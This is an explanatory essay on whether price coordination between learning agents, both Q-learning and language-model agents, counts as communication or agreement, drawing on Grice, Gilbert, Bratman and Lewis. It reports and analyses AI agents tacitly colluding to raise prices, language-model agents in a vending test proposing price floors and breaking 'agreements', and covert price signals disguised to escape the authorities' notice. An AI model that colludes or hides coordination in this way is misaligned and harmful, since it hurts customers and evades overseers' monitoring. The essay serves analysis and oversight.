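# When signals between learning agents amount to communication or agreement

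## The question and the terms it needs

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and changes how it chooses based on the results. When several such agents act in the same setting, each learns partly from the others' behaviour, and over time their actions can become coordinated. Some agents exchange messages in the process, but coordination can also arise between agents that have no channel for messages. Philosophy, contract law and competition law each contain accounts of when behaviour counts as communication or as agreement. Those accounts were developed for people, and they disagree when applied to programs.

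Most of the evidence concerns prices. Hotels, landlords and petrol stations already use software that sets or recommends what they charge, according to the OECD background note *Algorithmic Competition* (2023). Agents built on language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT, have begun to trade as well. Anthropic, which develops Claude, suggests in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that dealings between agents could plausibly come to outnumber dealings that involve people.

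### Four scenes

In each scene two sellers offer similar goods to the same customers, and software sets both sellers' prices.

In Scene A, each agent sees only the other's prices and its own profits. Both begin by trying prices more or less at random. After many periods, both have learned to keep their prices well above the competitive level. Researchers often simulate this scene. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, for example, Frick (2026) studied pairs of agents that observed only market prices and their own profits.

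In Scene B the agents again see only prices, but one of them makes brief price moves that the other has learned to follow. For example, the first agent raises its price for a minute at three in the morning and then puts it back. When the shops open, both agents raise their prices. Hardly anyone buys at three in the morning, so the first agent loses almost no sales by signalling then. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) records a concern that algorithms may let firms signal a price rise without losing customers, and the theoretical possibility that self-learning algorithms could develop signalling of their own.

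In Scene C, two language-model agents write to each other, and one offers to hold its price if the other does. Something close to this happened in a 2026 test by the evaluation company Andon Labs, in which three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to the trade publication Vending Times, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, while Claude Opus 5 broke 11 "agreements". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives the same number but calls them "truces". To use either word is to assume that the emails produced something that could be broken.

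In Scene D, both sellers take their prices from the same program, supplied by a third firm. They don't write to each other and may not watch each other's prices. This description leaves much open. In a joint study summarised by the OECD, the French and German competition authorities distinguish alignment of code (the program applies the same or a similar method for both sellers) from alignment of data (the program draws on information from both). They also ask whether each seller knows that its rival uses the program.

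Coordination is easiest with two sellers. As *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, theory since the 1960s predicts that high prices are harder to sustain with more firms, and laboratory experiments with people have found the same.

### Information, communication, agreement

People who discuss such scenes tend to ask whether the agents are "colluding", a word that combines several questions. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion*, which followed a 2017 meeting, warned that algorithms could replace explicit collusion with tacit coordination. The same sentence described this as carrying out "a collusive agreement without direct communication". One point in dispute is whether tacit coordination involves an agreement at all.

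The least demanding question is whether information passes from one seller to another. It does if the second seller can predict something more accurately after observing the first. No one has to intend this. For example, rivals can learn something about a seller's costs and plans from a price on its website. In Scene A, information passes in every period.

Communication takes more than being informative. Chimney smoke is informative, but smoke that a lookout sends up from a hilltop is also a message. On some accounts, this is because the lookout has an intention that the audience is supposed to recognise. On others, it is because the practice of sending up smoke exists, or persists, because of its effect on those who see it. This difference makes Scene B hard. The brief price move has a regular effect on the other agent and may well persist because of that effect, yet it's possible that no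 person or program meant anything by it.

Engineers draw the line more simply. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's history as a sequence of observations, messages received and actions taken, and uses a separate function to specify which agent can send messages to which at each moment. If that function is zero throughout, Scenes A and B are both message-free by definition. This is a good way to record which channels the agents had, but it can't settle whether one agent's prices functioned as messages, because it classifies every price as an observation.

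Parties to an agreement each take on a commitment to the other, so a party who backs out lets the other down as well as surprising them. Communication can happen without any such commitment, since a threat, a boast or a rejected offer can be understood and still commit nobody to anything. In Scene C, the first agent's email appears to be an offer, but the scene shows no acceptance. If the second agent doesn't reply and keeps its price unchanged, it may have accepted the offer, or it may have worked out that keeping its price unchanged is profitable.

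Agents can produce agreements that people honour. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled on behalf of human participants and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants treated the deals as settled and handed over the goods. In Scene C, it is unclear whether anyone backs the email in this way.

The three questions need separate answers, because a scene can rank higher on one and lower on another. In Scene D, the common program could use public data to raise both prices without either seller learning anything about the other. But if each seller signed up on the understanding that the other would too, Scene D may involve more of an agreement than Scene A, where the agents track each other's every move.

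The label matters chiefly because rivals who agree to fix prices ordinarily break competition law, while rivals who match each other's prices without any agreement or contact generally do not. It also matters for oversight, since a supervisor who checks the agents' messages will find none in Scene A.

### What a learning agent does

Most of the agents in simulations of Scene A use reinforcement learning. The OECD describes this as a kind of trial and error in which the program varies what it does, observes a reward and tries to maximise it. For a pricing agent, the reward is profit. Nobody tells the agent which price is right. It also doesn't need to be told that it has a rival, because the rival's behaviour shows up in the prices and profits it observes.

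The simplest common version, Q-learning, works with a table. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, use the set-up that Emilio Calvano and colleagues made standard. Each seller can charge one of 15 prices. The agent's "state", meaning everything it takes into account, is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The table has a row for each state and a column for each price the agent could charge next, which makes 3,375 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the profit, present and future, that follows from charging that price in that state. After every period the agent corrects one entry:

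new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new state)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in this set-up, determines how far a single result moves the estimate. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so a unit of profit one period from now counts for 0.95 of a unit today. The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry in the current row, but it occasionally tries a price at random. These experiments become rarer during training and eventually stop.

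A table like this can come to act as a rule for responding to a rival. Suppose the highest entries are for low prices in the rows where the rival has just charged a low price, and for high prices in the rows where both sellers have just charged high prices. The agent will then respond to a price cut with a price cut, although its code contains no instruction to retaliate.

A language-model agent sets its price differently. Developers train a large language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. An agent built on such a model receives a written account of its task and situation and writes a decision, which other software carries out. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), for instance, the instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.7 stated that it owned a vending machine, that its job was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell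 below zero.

The model inside such an agent typically stays the same while the agent runs. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) treats it as a fixed asset that nonetheless drives the agent's adaptation. The agent adapts because a record of past prices and results goes back into the model as text, and different text leads to different decisions. This makes it a learning agent in the sense used here, though what it learns lasts only as long as the record does. A Q-learning agent's experience, by contrast, changes the table it uses to choose.

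Language also lets outsiders instruct an agent and read its reasoning. They can ask a language-model agent to compete fairly, which is impossible with a Q-learning agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) includes a test of whether a simple prompt asking agents to avoid tacit collusion, without specifying how, could disrupt it. In the same experiments, agents wrote out their reasoning. One that planned to price just below its rival's lower price point wrote that "I can capture a significant portion of the market while maintaining profitability." A Q-learning agent's table of numbers contains no such explanation, though how far these sentences reveal an intention is a further question. An agent that can write reasons can also write to its competitor, which makes Scene C possible.

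### How high prices can last without messages

Sellers who exchange no promises can still keep prices high if they watch and respond to each other. This is tacit coordination, which economists call tacit collusion when it raises prices. Their standard explanation is based on reward and punishment. A price cut brings in customers today, but if it also starts a price war, the seller may lose more than it gains. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces this explanation to work by George Stigler, James Friedman, and Edward Green and Robert Porter.

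In this example, each seller earns 10 per period when the two compete and 15 when both hold high prices. A seller that undercuts while the other holds earns 22 for one period. Both sellers follow what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, after Friedman, call a trigger strategy. They hold the high price until either one undercuts, then compete permanently. As before, δ is the weight on the next period's profit.

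A seller that holds earns 15 + 15δ + 15δ² + …, which comes to 15/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns 22 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and holding pays at least as well when

15 ≥ 22(1 − δ) + 10δ, that is, when δ ≥ (22 − 15)/(22 − 10) = 7/12, or about 0.58.

Undercutting gains 7 once and loses 5 in every period afterwards. At a weight of 0.5, those losses are worth 5 today, so undercutting is profitable. At 0.6 they are worth 7.5, so it isn't. At 0.95, the weight in the Q-learning set-up, they are worth 95, far more than the gain of 7.

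The result depends on how long the punishment lasts. With these numbers, one period of competition would not deter a price cut, because a loss of 5 can't outweigh a gain of 7 at any weight up to 1. Two periods are enough only if the weight is about 0.78 or more. Quick detection also strengthens deterrence, because a rival whose price cut is spotted within minutes has only minutes to profit, and over so short a period the next period's profit counts for nearly as much as this one's. Canada's Competition Bureau, quoted by the OECD, similarly says that where firms interact often, algorithms may enable them to punish deviations more effectively.

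The threat must also be one that a seller would carry out, as it is in the example. If the other seller will compete whatever happens, charging a high price only loses customers to that seller, so competing is the best reply.

None of this explains how the sellers arrive at high prices. Competing in every period is just as stable as the trigger strategy, and many prices in between could be stable too. People in this position would want to talk, and the offer in Scene C is an attempt to settle by message which pattern to follow. In Scene A, only trial and error is available, and it may lead to a different pattern.

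High prices don't prove that a threat is behind them, either. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports a result by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and two other computer scientists. They paired a well-behaved learning algorithm with a seller that draws its prices at random from a fixed probability distribution and ignores its rival. That seller can't threaten anyone because it never reacts. Prices still rose, and neither side could gain by switching to another algorithm. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, says this isn't collusion, because collusion is "a two-way thing" that a single player must be able to refuse.

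The same doubt applies to the simulations in Scene A. Frick found that learned punishments made one-period undercutting unprofitable in 36% of runs. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning experiments, the one-period undercut that researchers usually test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they froze each agent's strategy and calculated the best possible departure from the high price, that departure increased profit by 17.5% on average. They interpret this to mean that high prices lasted because the agents never tried that departure, not because the rival's response would have made it unprofitable.

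## Communication and agreement as matters of intention

One influential account explains communication by what the sender intends. Its classic statement is Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". If a child's spots mean measles, then the child has measles, and nobody means anything by the spots. Grice calls this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, but the conductor, who means something by the rings, may be mistaken. Grice calls this non-natural meaning.

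A price can have natural meaning. If a seller raises its price only when its costs rise, a higher price means higher costs in the way that spots mean measles. A rival can learn about the seller's costs from the price, although the seller hasn't told the rival anything.

Grice argues that non-natural meaning is more than an association people have picked up through training. In his example, people tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers have generally learned to conclude that they are going to one. But a man who puts on his tail coat isn't thereby telling anyone where he is going. An account based on associations also leaves out what a particular person means on a particular occasion, which can differ from what the sign usually means.

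### What a speaker has to intend

Grice reaches a definition of meaning by trying simpler ones and finding counterexamples. One of these shows that meaning something takes more than intending to make someone believe it. A man leaves another person's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends the detective to believe something, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan depends on the detective not recognizing his intention.

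So the speaker must also want the audience to recognise the intention. This condition is still too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and presumably doesn't mind her knowing that he wants this. Grice thinks Herod has openly let her know that John is dead but hasn't told her so, since she can see the head for herself.

Grice compares a photograph with a drawing to show the role that recognising an intention plays in communication. Someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, so it makes little difference whether he recognises why he is being shown it. If the same person draws the scene instead, the drawing will persuade Mr X only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him rather than as a doodle. Grice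 holds that the person means something by the drawing but not by showing the photograph.

This gives three conditions. A speaker means something by an act if the speaker intends:

1. the act to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief or an action;
2. the audience to recognise that intention;
3. this recognition to be at least part of the audience's reason for responding.

The act can be anything, including a gesture or, in principle, a price. A policeman who stops a car by waving satisfies the conditions, but one who stops it by standing in its way does not, because the driver would have to brake whatever the policeman intended. Grice also insists that recognition must give the audience a reason and not merely trigger a reaction. A grunt would not mean anything in this sense if the listener blushed automatically on recognising it as a request to blush.

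The account has several strengths. It distinguishes telling people something from leaving them to find it out, and it allows for a speaker who is wrong or lying. It also covers signals that nobody has used before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* gives Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's example of a woman who answers "How are you feeling?" by pulling a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. Her listener has no convention or earlier use to rely on, and understands her by working out what she is trying to convey.

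Automatic signals fit Grice's intention-based account of meaning less neatly. He accepts that a traffic light's change to red means that traffic is to stop, but finds it unnatural to say that somebody, such as the local authority, meant this by the change. He suggests only that the meaning involves "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions."

### Intentions that stay hidden

The three conditions turned out to be too weak. Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, described a person, here called Sam, who satisfies all of them without trying to communicate. Sam wants Ann to believe something and plants evidence for it where she will find it. Ann is watching, and Sam knows this, but she doesn't know that he knows. Sam expects her to see that the evidence is fake and to reason that he wouldn't want her to believe this unless it were true. He therefore intends her to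 form the belief, to recognise that he wants her to form it, and to treat this as her reason. But Ann thinks Sam is acting behind her back. She doesn't take him to be telling her anything, and he isn't trying to make her think he is.

Strawson's remedy was to add a fourth condition, that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise that they are meant to recognise the original aim. He suspected that even this might not be enough. Stephen Schiffer, an American philosopher of language, confirmed the suspicion in 1972 with a series of examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) retells in adapted form. Alice is playing the piano when Bob walks in. She wants him to go, so she sings in a raucous voice that she knows he can't stand. She wants him to think that she is relying on the noise to drive him out, but to leave because he realises that she wants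 him gone. Strawson's condition excludes this case, since Alice is hiding how she means her singing to work. A few days later she does it again, having arranged for a friend to warn Bob about the trick. Now she wants him to see how the singing is supposed to work but to think that she doesn't want him to see it. This meets Strawson's condition, although Alice is still hiding one of her intentions. Schiffer argued that each further condition of this kind would allow a further deception, so the list would never end.

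Schiffer's solution was to require full openness in a single condition. When two people sit facing each other with a candle on the table between them, each knows that the candle is there, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this too, and so on. Schiffer called this mutual knowledge. David Lewis had independently developed a similar idea under the now more usual name of common knowledge. *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning* (Schiffer, 2017) gives a short version of the definition, in which the speaker intends it to be mutual knowledge that the act has some feature and, on the basis of that feature, that the speaker is trying to get the audience actively to believe something. The feature might be that the act is an utterance of a sentence with a familiar meaning or, in the aspirin case, that the bottle is an obvious sign of feeling ill. This version also drops Grice's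 third condition, which requires the audience to respond *because* they recognise the intention.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why many philosophers think an endless series of things to know is harmless, though it may seem worse than an endless series of conditions. A fact is common knowledge if everyone learns it in a way that also lets them know that everyone has learned it that way. The two people at the table satisfy this just by seeing the candle and each other. Each could then work out as many further levels as they liked, but in practice nobody needs more than a few. Grice was not persuaded and preferred simply to rule out hidden intentions. Critics found this ad hoc, and Kent Bach and Robert Harnish asked why a definition should exclude such elaborate deceptions but allow ordinary lies.

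Openness in this sense concerns only the speaker and the audience. Two people who exchange a prearranged wink across a crowded room still communicate, even if no one else understands the wink.

### Objections to the account

People who write diaries or rehearse speeches in empty rooms mean something by their words, though they have no audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of an employee who reads out train departures over a station loudspeaker without caring whether any passenger believes them. The employee surely still communicates that the London train leaves at four. Defenders of Grice reply that a diarist writes for a possible future reader. They treat the announcement as meaningful in a derivative sense, because people who use those words normally do intend to inform somebody. William Alston, another philosopher of language, doubted that this reply works. The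 announcer is the harder case, and much of what software sends out is similarly routine.

Other speakers have an audience but lack the specific intention that the account requires. In *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, Pavese and Radulescu describe a thief lost in a dark monastery who hears someone coming. The stranger speaks one of two languages, and the thief can't tell which. The same string of sounds happens to mean "Where is the library?" in one language and "Where is the chapel?" in the other. Both buildings are close to the thief's escape route, so he says it, knowing that either answer will do. The stranger speaks the first language and gives him directions to the library. The thief seems clearly to have asked about the library, though he didn't intend to ask about it in particular. A defender of the account could say that he had a conditional intention, to ask about the library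 *if* the stranger spoke that language. But the stranger will credit him with an unconditional intention, which he doesn't have, so strictly speaking the stranger hasn't recognised his intention.

The most general objection is that the account requires too much of ordinary minds. To tell someone that the coffee is ready, a speaker has to intend the listener to recognize that she intends him to believe it. Conversation seems much more automatic than that. Grice had already said that he did not want to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and that people seldom put their intentions into words. Listeners judge those intentions by normal usage and context, which is how they know that a man who calls for a pump at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

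The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a defence of Grice by Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez, who say that he described the task that speakers and listeners perform, not the steps by which they perform it. Two machines can both calculate 2x² even if one squares x and doubles the result while the other adds x to itself and multiplies the sum by x. Likewise, people could do what Grice described without running through his conditions one by one. Ruth Millikan, a critic of Grice, thinks this defence concedes too much, because intentions that people *could* form on reflection but don't use while talking can't cause them to talk as they do.

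Young children illustrate the problem. They communicate flexibly soon after their first birthday, but by the usual tests they don't understand that other people can have false beliefs until they are between three and a half and four. Deaf children of hearing parents learn words for mental states late, and they also learn to reason about mental states late. If language comes first, it can't depend on reasoning about other people's minds. Some psychologists reply that infants show sensitivity to others' mental states before they can speak, but the evidence is disputed. The philosopher Richard Moore has instead tried to reduce the demands of the intention-based account so that a child or an ape might meet them.

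These replies defend the account by making the intentions it requires less explicit, without restoring the idea that speakers consciously plan each remark. Making the intentions less explicit also makes it less obvious what would disqualify a program from having them.

### Agreement as a shared plan

Agreement requires more than successful communication, and the legal phrase "meeting of minds" suggests that the extra element is also a matter of what the parties intend. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether ordinary individual intentions are enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* treats this as a central question about everything people do together, from walking to painting a house.

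The American philosopher Michael Bratman thinks that individual intentions are enough if they interlock in the right way. On the account he published in 1993, two people share an intention to paint a house if:

- each of them intends that they paint it;
- each intends that they do so because of both of their intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together;
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

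Their plans don't fit together if one intends to paint the whole house red and the other blue, but they can have different reasons for painting it. The requirement that they act because of *both* intentions excludes cases where one plans to trick or force the other into helping.

It is odd for me to intend that *we* paint the house, since your part is up to you, not me. Bratman answers that the two intentions support each other. Each person will go on intending to paint if, and only if, the other does, and each knows whether the other still intends to. Each can therefore expect the house to get painted if they both act as they intend.

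A harder problem is that something very similar is true of people who merely take account of each other. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. For example, two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road are in a Nash equilibrium if both keep left. Each intends to keep left because the other will, and this is common knowledge, but they don't seem to be doing anything together. Bratman can reply that each driver intends only to keep to one side, and doesn't intend that the two of them pass safely by way of both drivers' plans. This distinction is subtle, and it is even subtler when both parties want the joint result, as two sellers with high prices do.

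### Agreement as joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that shared plans leave out what matters most about agreements, which is that the parties owe each other something. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) first argues against the standard view that an agreement is an exchange of promises. For example, if Mike suggests that he walk the dog at three and Jane feed it at five, and Jane says that's fine, then on the standard view Mike has promised to walk the dog and Jane has promised to feed it.

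Gilbert has two objections to treating an agreement as an exchange of promises. Suppose Mike promises to walk Fido at three, and Jane then promises to feed him. Mike is briefly bound while Jane is not, whereas an agreement binds them both at the same time. The promises are also independent, so if Mike fails to walk Fido, Jane still has to feed him. In an agreement, Gilbert says, neither obligation holds without the other.

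Making the promises conditional doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Mike promises to walk Fido *if* Jane feeds him, and Jane promises to feed him *if* Mike walks him. Neither yet has a reason to act, because each is obliged to act only if the other does. Suppose instead that Mike says, "On condition that you promise to feed him, I promise to walk him", and Jane promises. They may then become bound at the same moment, but Jane would again still be bound by her promise if Mike broke his. Defenders of the standard view reply that Gilbert's examples are exchanges only in a thin sense, and that promises exchanged in a fuller sense can amount to an agreement.

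Gilbert argues instead that an agreement is a joint decision. When Molly decides to have lunch in the cafeteria, she gives herself a reason to go there, but she can get rid of it by changing her mind. A joint decision rests on what Gilbert calls a joint commitment. The parties create it together, and neither can cancel it alone unless they have some special understanding. Gilbert compares it to a string that two people hold taut between them, which neither can do without the other. One party can still break the commitment, but that is a violation rather than a change of mind.

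People create a joint commitment quite easily. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) gives the example of Bob, who says "Shall we dance?", and Lily, who says "Yes! Let's". Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and this is common knowledge between them, which is enough to commit them. Each has the standing to demand that the other dance and to rebuke the other for not dancing. This standing doesn't depend on what they agreed to do, though the content of the agreement does affect what they ought to do all things considered. It would follow that two firms can have a real agreement to fix prices even if no court would enforce it, and that one can feel cheated when the other undercuts.

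The two accounts overlap a good deal, since both involve common knowledge and explain how people act as a unit without supposing that a group has a mind of its own. Bratman claims that his theory is simpler because it uses only individual intentions. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, questions that claim.

Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts disagree about people who coordinate without owing each other anything. Suppose two neighbours run together every morning. Each intends that they run together and adjusts route and pace to suit the other, and they both know all this. They have also told each other that they are making no commitment and that neither can complain if the other doesn't turn up. On Bratman's account the neighbours share an intention, because they meet his conditions, none of which mentions an obligation. On Gilbert's account they don't, because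 sharing an intention requires a joint commitment, which they have declined to make. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, accordingly includes the parties' obligations to one another, and the need for the others' concurrence before leaving early, among the features an account of acting together must explain.

The case would be different if the neighbours had said only that either could stop whenever they liked. Gilbert allows for special understandings under which one party may cancel a joint commitment, so the neighbours might still have a joint commitment that is easy to leave.

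### The four scenes, if the agents have intentions

Communication and agreement both require intentions of a particular kind. So even if the pricing agents have intentions, which is disputed, they may not be communicating or agreeing.

In Scene A, where the agents see only prices and their own profits, each might intend only to earn as much as it can, given how its rival responds. An agent with that intention doesn't mean anything by its prices, though they are informative in the way that spots are a sign of measles. Even a price cut that punishes a rival for undercutting need not be a message. If it works by taking away the rival's customers, it is like the policeman who stands in the road to stop a car. It would mean "don't do that again" only if the agent cut its price intending the rival to recognise a warning and hold back for that reason.

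Neither agent in Scene A has expressed any readiness to be committed, so on Gilbert's account there is no agreement. The result is less clear on Bratman's account. If each agent intends that *they* keep prices high, and intends this to happen through both agents' plans, they come close to sharing an intention. But these intentions would also have to be common knowledge, and an agent that sees only prices has little evidence of what its rival intends. Two agents that each follow a trigger strategy, holding the high price until the other undercuts, might no more share an intention than the drivers who keep left do.

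Scene B is a better case for communication. When the leading agent moves its price at three in the morning, it takes hardly any customers from its rival, so the move can have an effect only if the rival treats it as a sign. That makes it more like waving than like standing in the road. Whether the leader means anything by the move depends on how it expects the move to work. It may intend the rival to see the move as a proposal to raise prices and to go along with it for that reason, which is speaker meaning. Or it may have found that the rival raises its price after such a move, and make the move to trigger that response. In that case it is exploiting a habit and means nothing by the move, as with the grunt that makes someone blush.

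The leader's move could also fail to count as communication if the leader hides part of its intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Dennis Stampe's example of an employee who is playing bridge against his boss and wants the boss to win. When the employee gets a good hand, he smiles in a way that is almost, but not quite, like a spontaneous smile. He wants the boss to notice that the smile is fake and conclude that he has a good hand and wants the boss to know it, but not to realise that he meant the fake smile to be noticed. An agent that disguised its price move as a glitch, and hoped its rival would see through the disguise in the same way, would fail the test of openness. The move would pass if both agents understood the disguise and meant it only to fool the authorities.

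Agreement in Scene B depends on the rival. People can accept a proposal with a nod, so the rival's price rise at opening time could in principle express acceptance. But it could equally be the rival's most profitable response to the price it expects. The leader would have grounds to complain about a later price cut only if the rise expressed acceptance.

In Scene C the agents write to each other, and if they have intentions, an email that offers to hold a price is a straightforward case of speaker meaning. In a footnote, Gilbert imagines writing to a stranger, "Would you answer all my e-mail messages if I answered all of yours?" If the stranger replies "Yes", they have an agreement, even though they have had no other dealings. By the same reasoning, a seller's agent that replied "Yes" to the offer would be bound. An agent that left its price alone without replying would not have expressed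 anything.

An agent might also reply "Yes" while planning to undercut. On Bratman's account the two agents would share no intention, because one of them never intended that they hold their prices. Gilbert's account emphasizes what the parties openly express, so she can more easily say that they made an agreement and that one of them broke it. The same question of whether the agents ever made an agreement arises about the broken "agreements" in the vending-machine test.

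The sellers in Scene D send each other nothing. If neither knows that its rival uses the same program, they have no shared intention on either account, however closely their prices move together. If each knows that the other uses it, and each intends the program to keep both their prices high, Bratman's conditions could hold, with the program working out the detailed plans and making them fit together. Gilbert's account would also require the sellers to have expressed to each other a readiness to be bound. Signing a contract with the software firm commits each seller to that firm. It could also count as expressing that readiness to the rival if the firm had told each seller that the other would join on the same terms, and both knew that it had told them both.

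## Communication as regular use or selected behaviour

Other philosophers explain communication without requiring an intention to be understood. Some ask whether senders use a sign regularly enough for receivers to rely on it. Others call a sign a signal if it persists because of its effect on those who respond to it. Both approaches are easier than Grice's to apply to pricing agents, since researchers can study what an agent does and how it came to do it without first deciding whether it has intentions.

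### Conventions without agreement

Words have their meanings by convention, but these conventions could hardly have begun as agreements, because people would have needed words to agree on the first words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" who meet to decide what to call a cow. For reasons like this, the philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that language rests on convention at all.

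In *Convention* (1969), Lewis answered Quine by explaining how a convention can arise without an agreement. He starts from coordination problems, in which people's interests largely coincide, there is more than one good way to act together, and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, had such a problem when its telephone system cut off all local calls after three minutes. To continue, one person had to ring back while the other waited, and it hardly mattered who did which. Residents soon settled on having the original caller ring back.

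On Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how people handle a recurring coordination problem is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone prefers to conform, provided that the others do.

An agreement is a good way to create these expectations, but people can manage without one. They may find a solution by luck, or all choose the option that stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling found that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing what stands out, and do much better than chance. Once a solution has worked, it sets a precedent. People expect it again, so they repeat it, which strengthens the expectation. Even when people agree, Lewis thinks they need not exchange promises. They can say what they currently intend to do, since each will then want to do what the others expect.

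Lewis's full definition adds that all this is common knowledge, partly because expectations about expectations help sustain a convention. When the line goes dead, I wait because I expect you to ring. I also expect you to expect me to wait, which gives me another reason to think you will ring. The requirement also excludes cases where people misunderstand each other. Suppose every driver keeps right because the others do, but each wrongly believes that the others do so out of habit and would keep right whatever anyone else did. The drivers satisfy the three conditions, but they don't know that they share a solution to a common problem.

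In one of Lewis's examples, a few "contented oligopolists" want to match each other's prices, but an explicit agreement would be an illegal conspiracy. They can still reach a tacit understanding, which Lewis equates with a convention, "by our ways of responding to each others' prices". For instance, they might all follow one firm's lead. The oligopolists must be contented because Lewis requires a convention to be a solution in which nobody would have been better off if *anyone* had acted differently, and an ordinary seller would benefit if its rival charged too much and lost customers.

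A seller who departs from such a convention acts against its own interest but does not necessarily break a commitment to anyone, so the sellers may have no agreement by Gilbert's standard. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, whose ideas Lewis developed, used the word "agreement" more broadly. He thought that people who act on a shared sense of their common interest have a "convention or agreement", even if they have promised nothing.

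Lewis's account requires minds, but it doesn't require an intention to be understood. He says that a child who conforms to the conventions of a language without having a reason to is not a party to them. A Q-learning agent, which uses a table of estimated profits, may be in the same position.

### The signalling game

Lewis also described a game in which signals start out meaningless. A sender observes which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get the same reward if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise.

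The simplest version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates it with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see whether the British are about to invade by land or by sea, and he wants to warn the colonists. He can hang one lantern or two, and the colonists must prepare for a landing or an attack by road.

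Lewis calls a perfect code a signalling system. This game has two. One lantern can mean land and two can mean sea, or the other way round. Both work equally well, so the meaning of the lanterns is a matter of convention.

The players can also get stuck in a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender gives the same signal in every state. Suppose the sexton always hangs up one lantern and the colonists always prepare for an attack by land. The colonists are right half the time. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, because the colonists ignore the lanterns and the sexton's signal doesn't depend on the route of the attack.

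An omission can also be a signal. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of a man who writes "CER" on his shopping list when he needs cereal. If "CER" isn't on the list, he can tell that he still has some.

### Learning a code from urns

Lewis's players work out what to do from what they expect of each other. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, asks whether players could arrive at a code without common knowledge or reasoning. His players just tend to repeat whatever has worked before in the same situation.

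He represents this tendency with urns. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, and each urn starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". The colonists have an urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball marked "land" and one marked "sea". In each round, the players draw a ball at random from the urn for the current situation or signal and act on it. Both players then put back the ball they drew, and they add another of the same kind only if the round succeeded.

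Suppose the first attack is by sea. The sexton draws "one lantern" from his sea urn, and the colonists draw "sea" from their one-lantern urn. The chance of this pair of draws was only one in four, but it succeeded, so each player adds a ball. At the next sea attack, the sexton will show one lantern with probability 2/3, and colonists who see one lantern will prepare for the sea with probability 2/3. Allowing for the possibility that he shows two lanterns instead, their chance of success is

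2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 61%.

One lantern now suggests the sea, so if the sexton shows it for a land attack, he will probably mislead the colonists. The chance of success for a land attack falls to

1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The first term in this sum is for one lantern and the second is for two. The second is larger, so 60% of the successes at this point will come from showing two lanterns. Successes with land attacks will therefore tend to add balls that link land with two lanterns, the other half of the code, even if nobody is aiming at a code.

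The table tracks how the urns change over that first success and then a second, in which the sexton shows two lanterns for a land attack and the colonists correctly prepare for it.

| | At the start | After one success | After two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton's land urn (one lantern : two lanterns) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 |
| Sexton's sea urn (one lantern : two lanterns) | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
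| Colonists' one-lantern urn (land : sea) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 2 |
| Colonists' two-lantern urn (land : sea) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 |
| Average chance of success in the next round | 50% | 51.4% | 55.6% |

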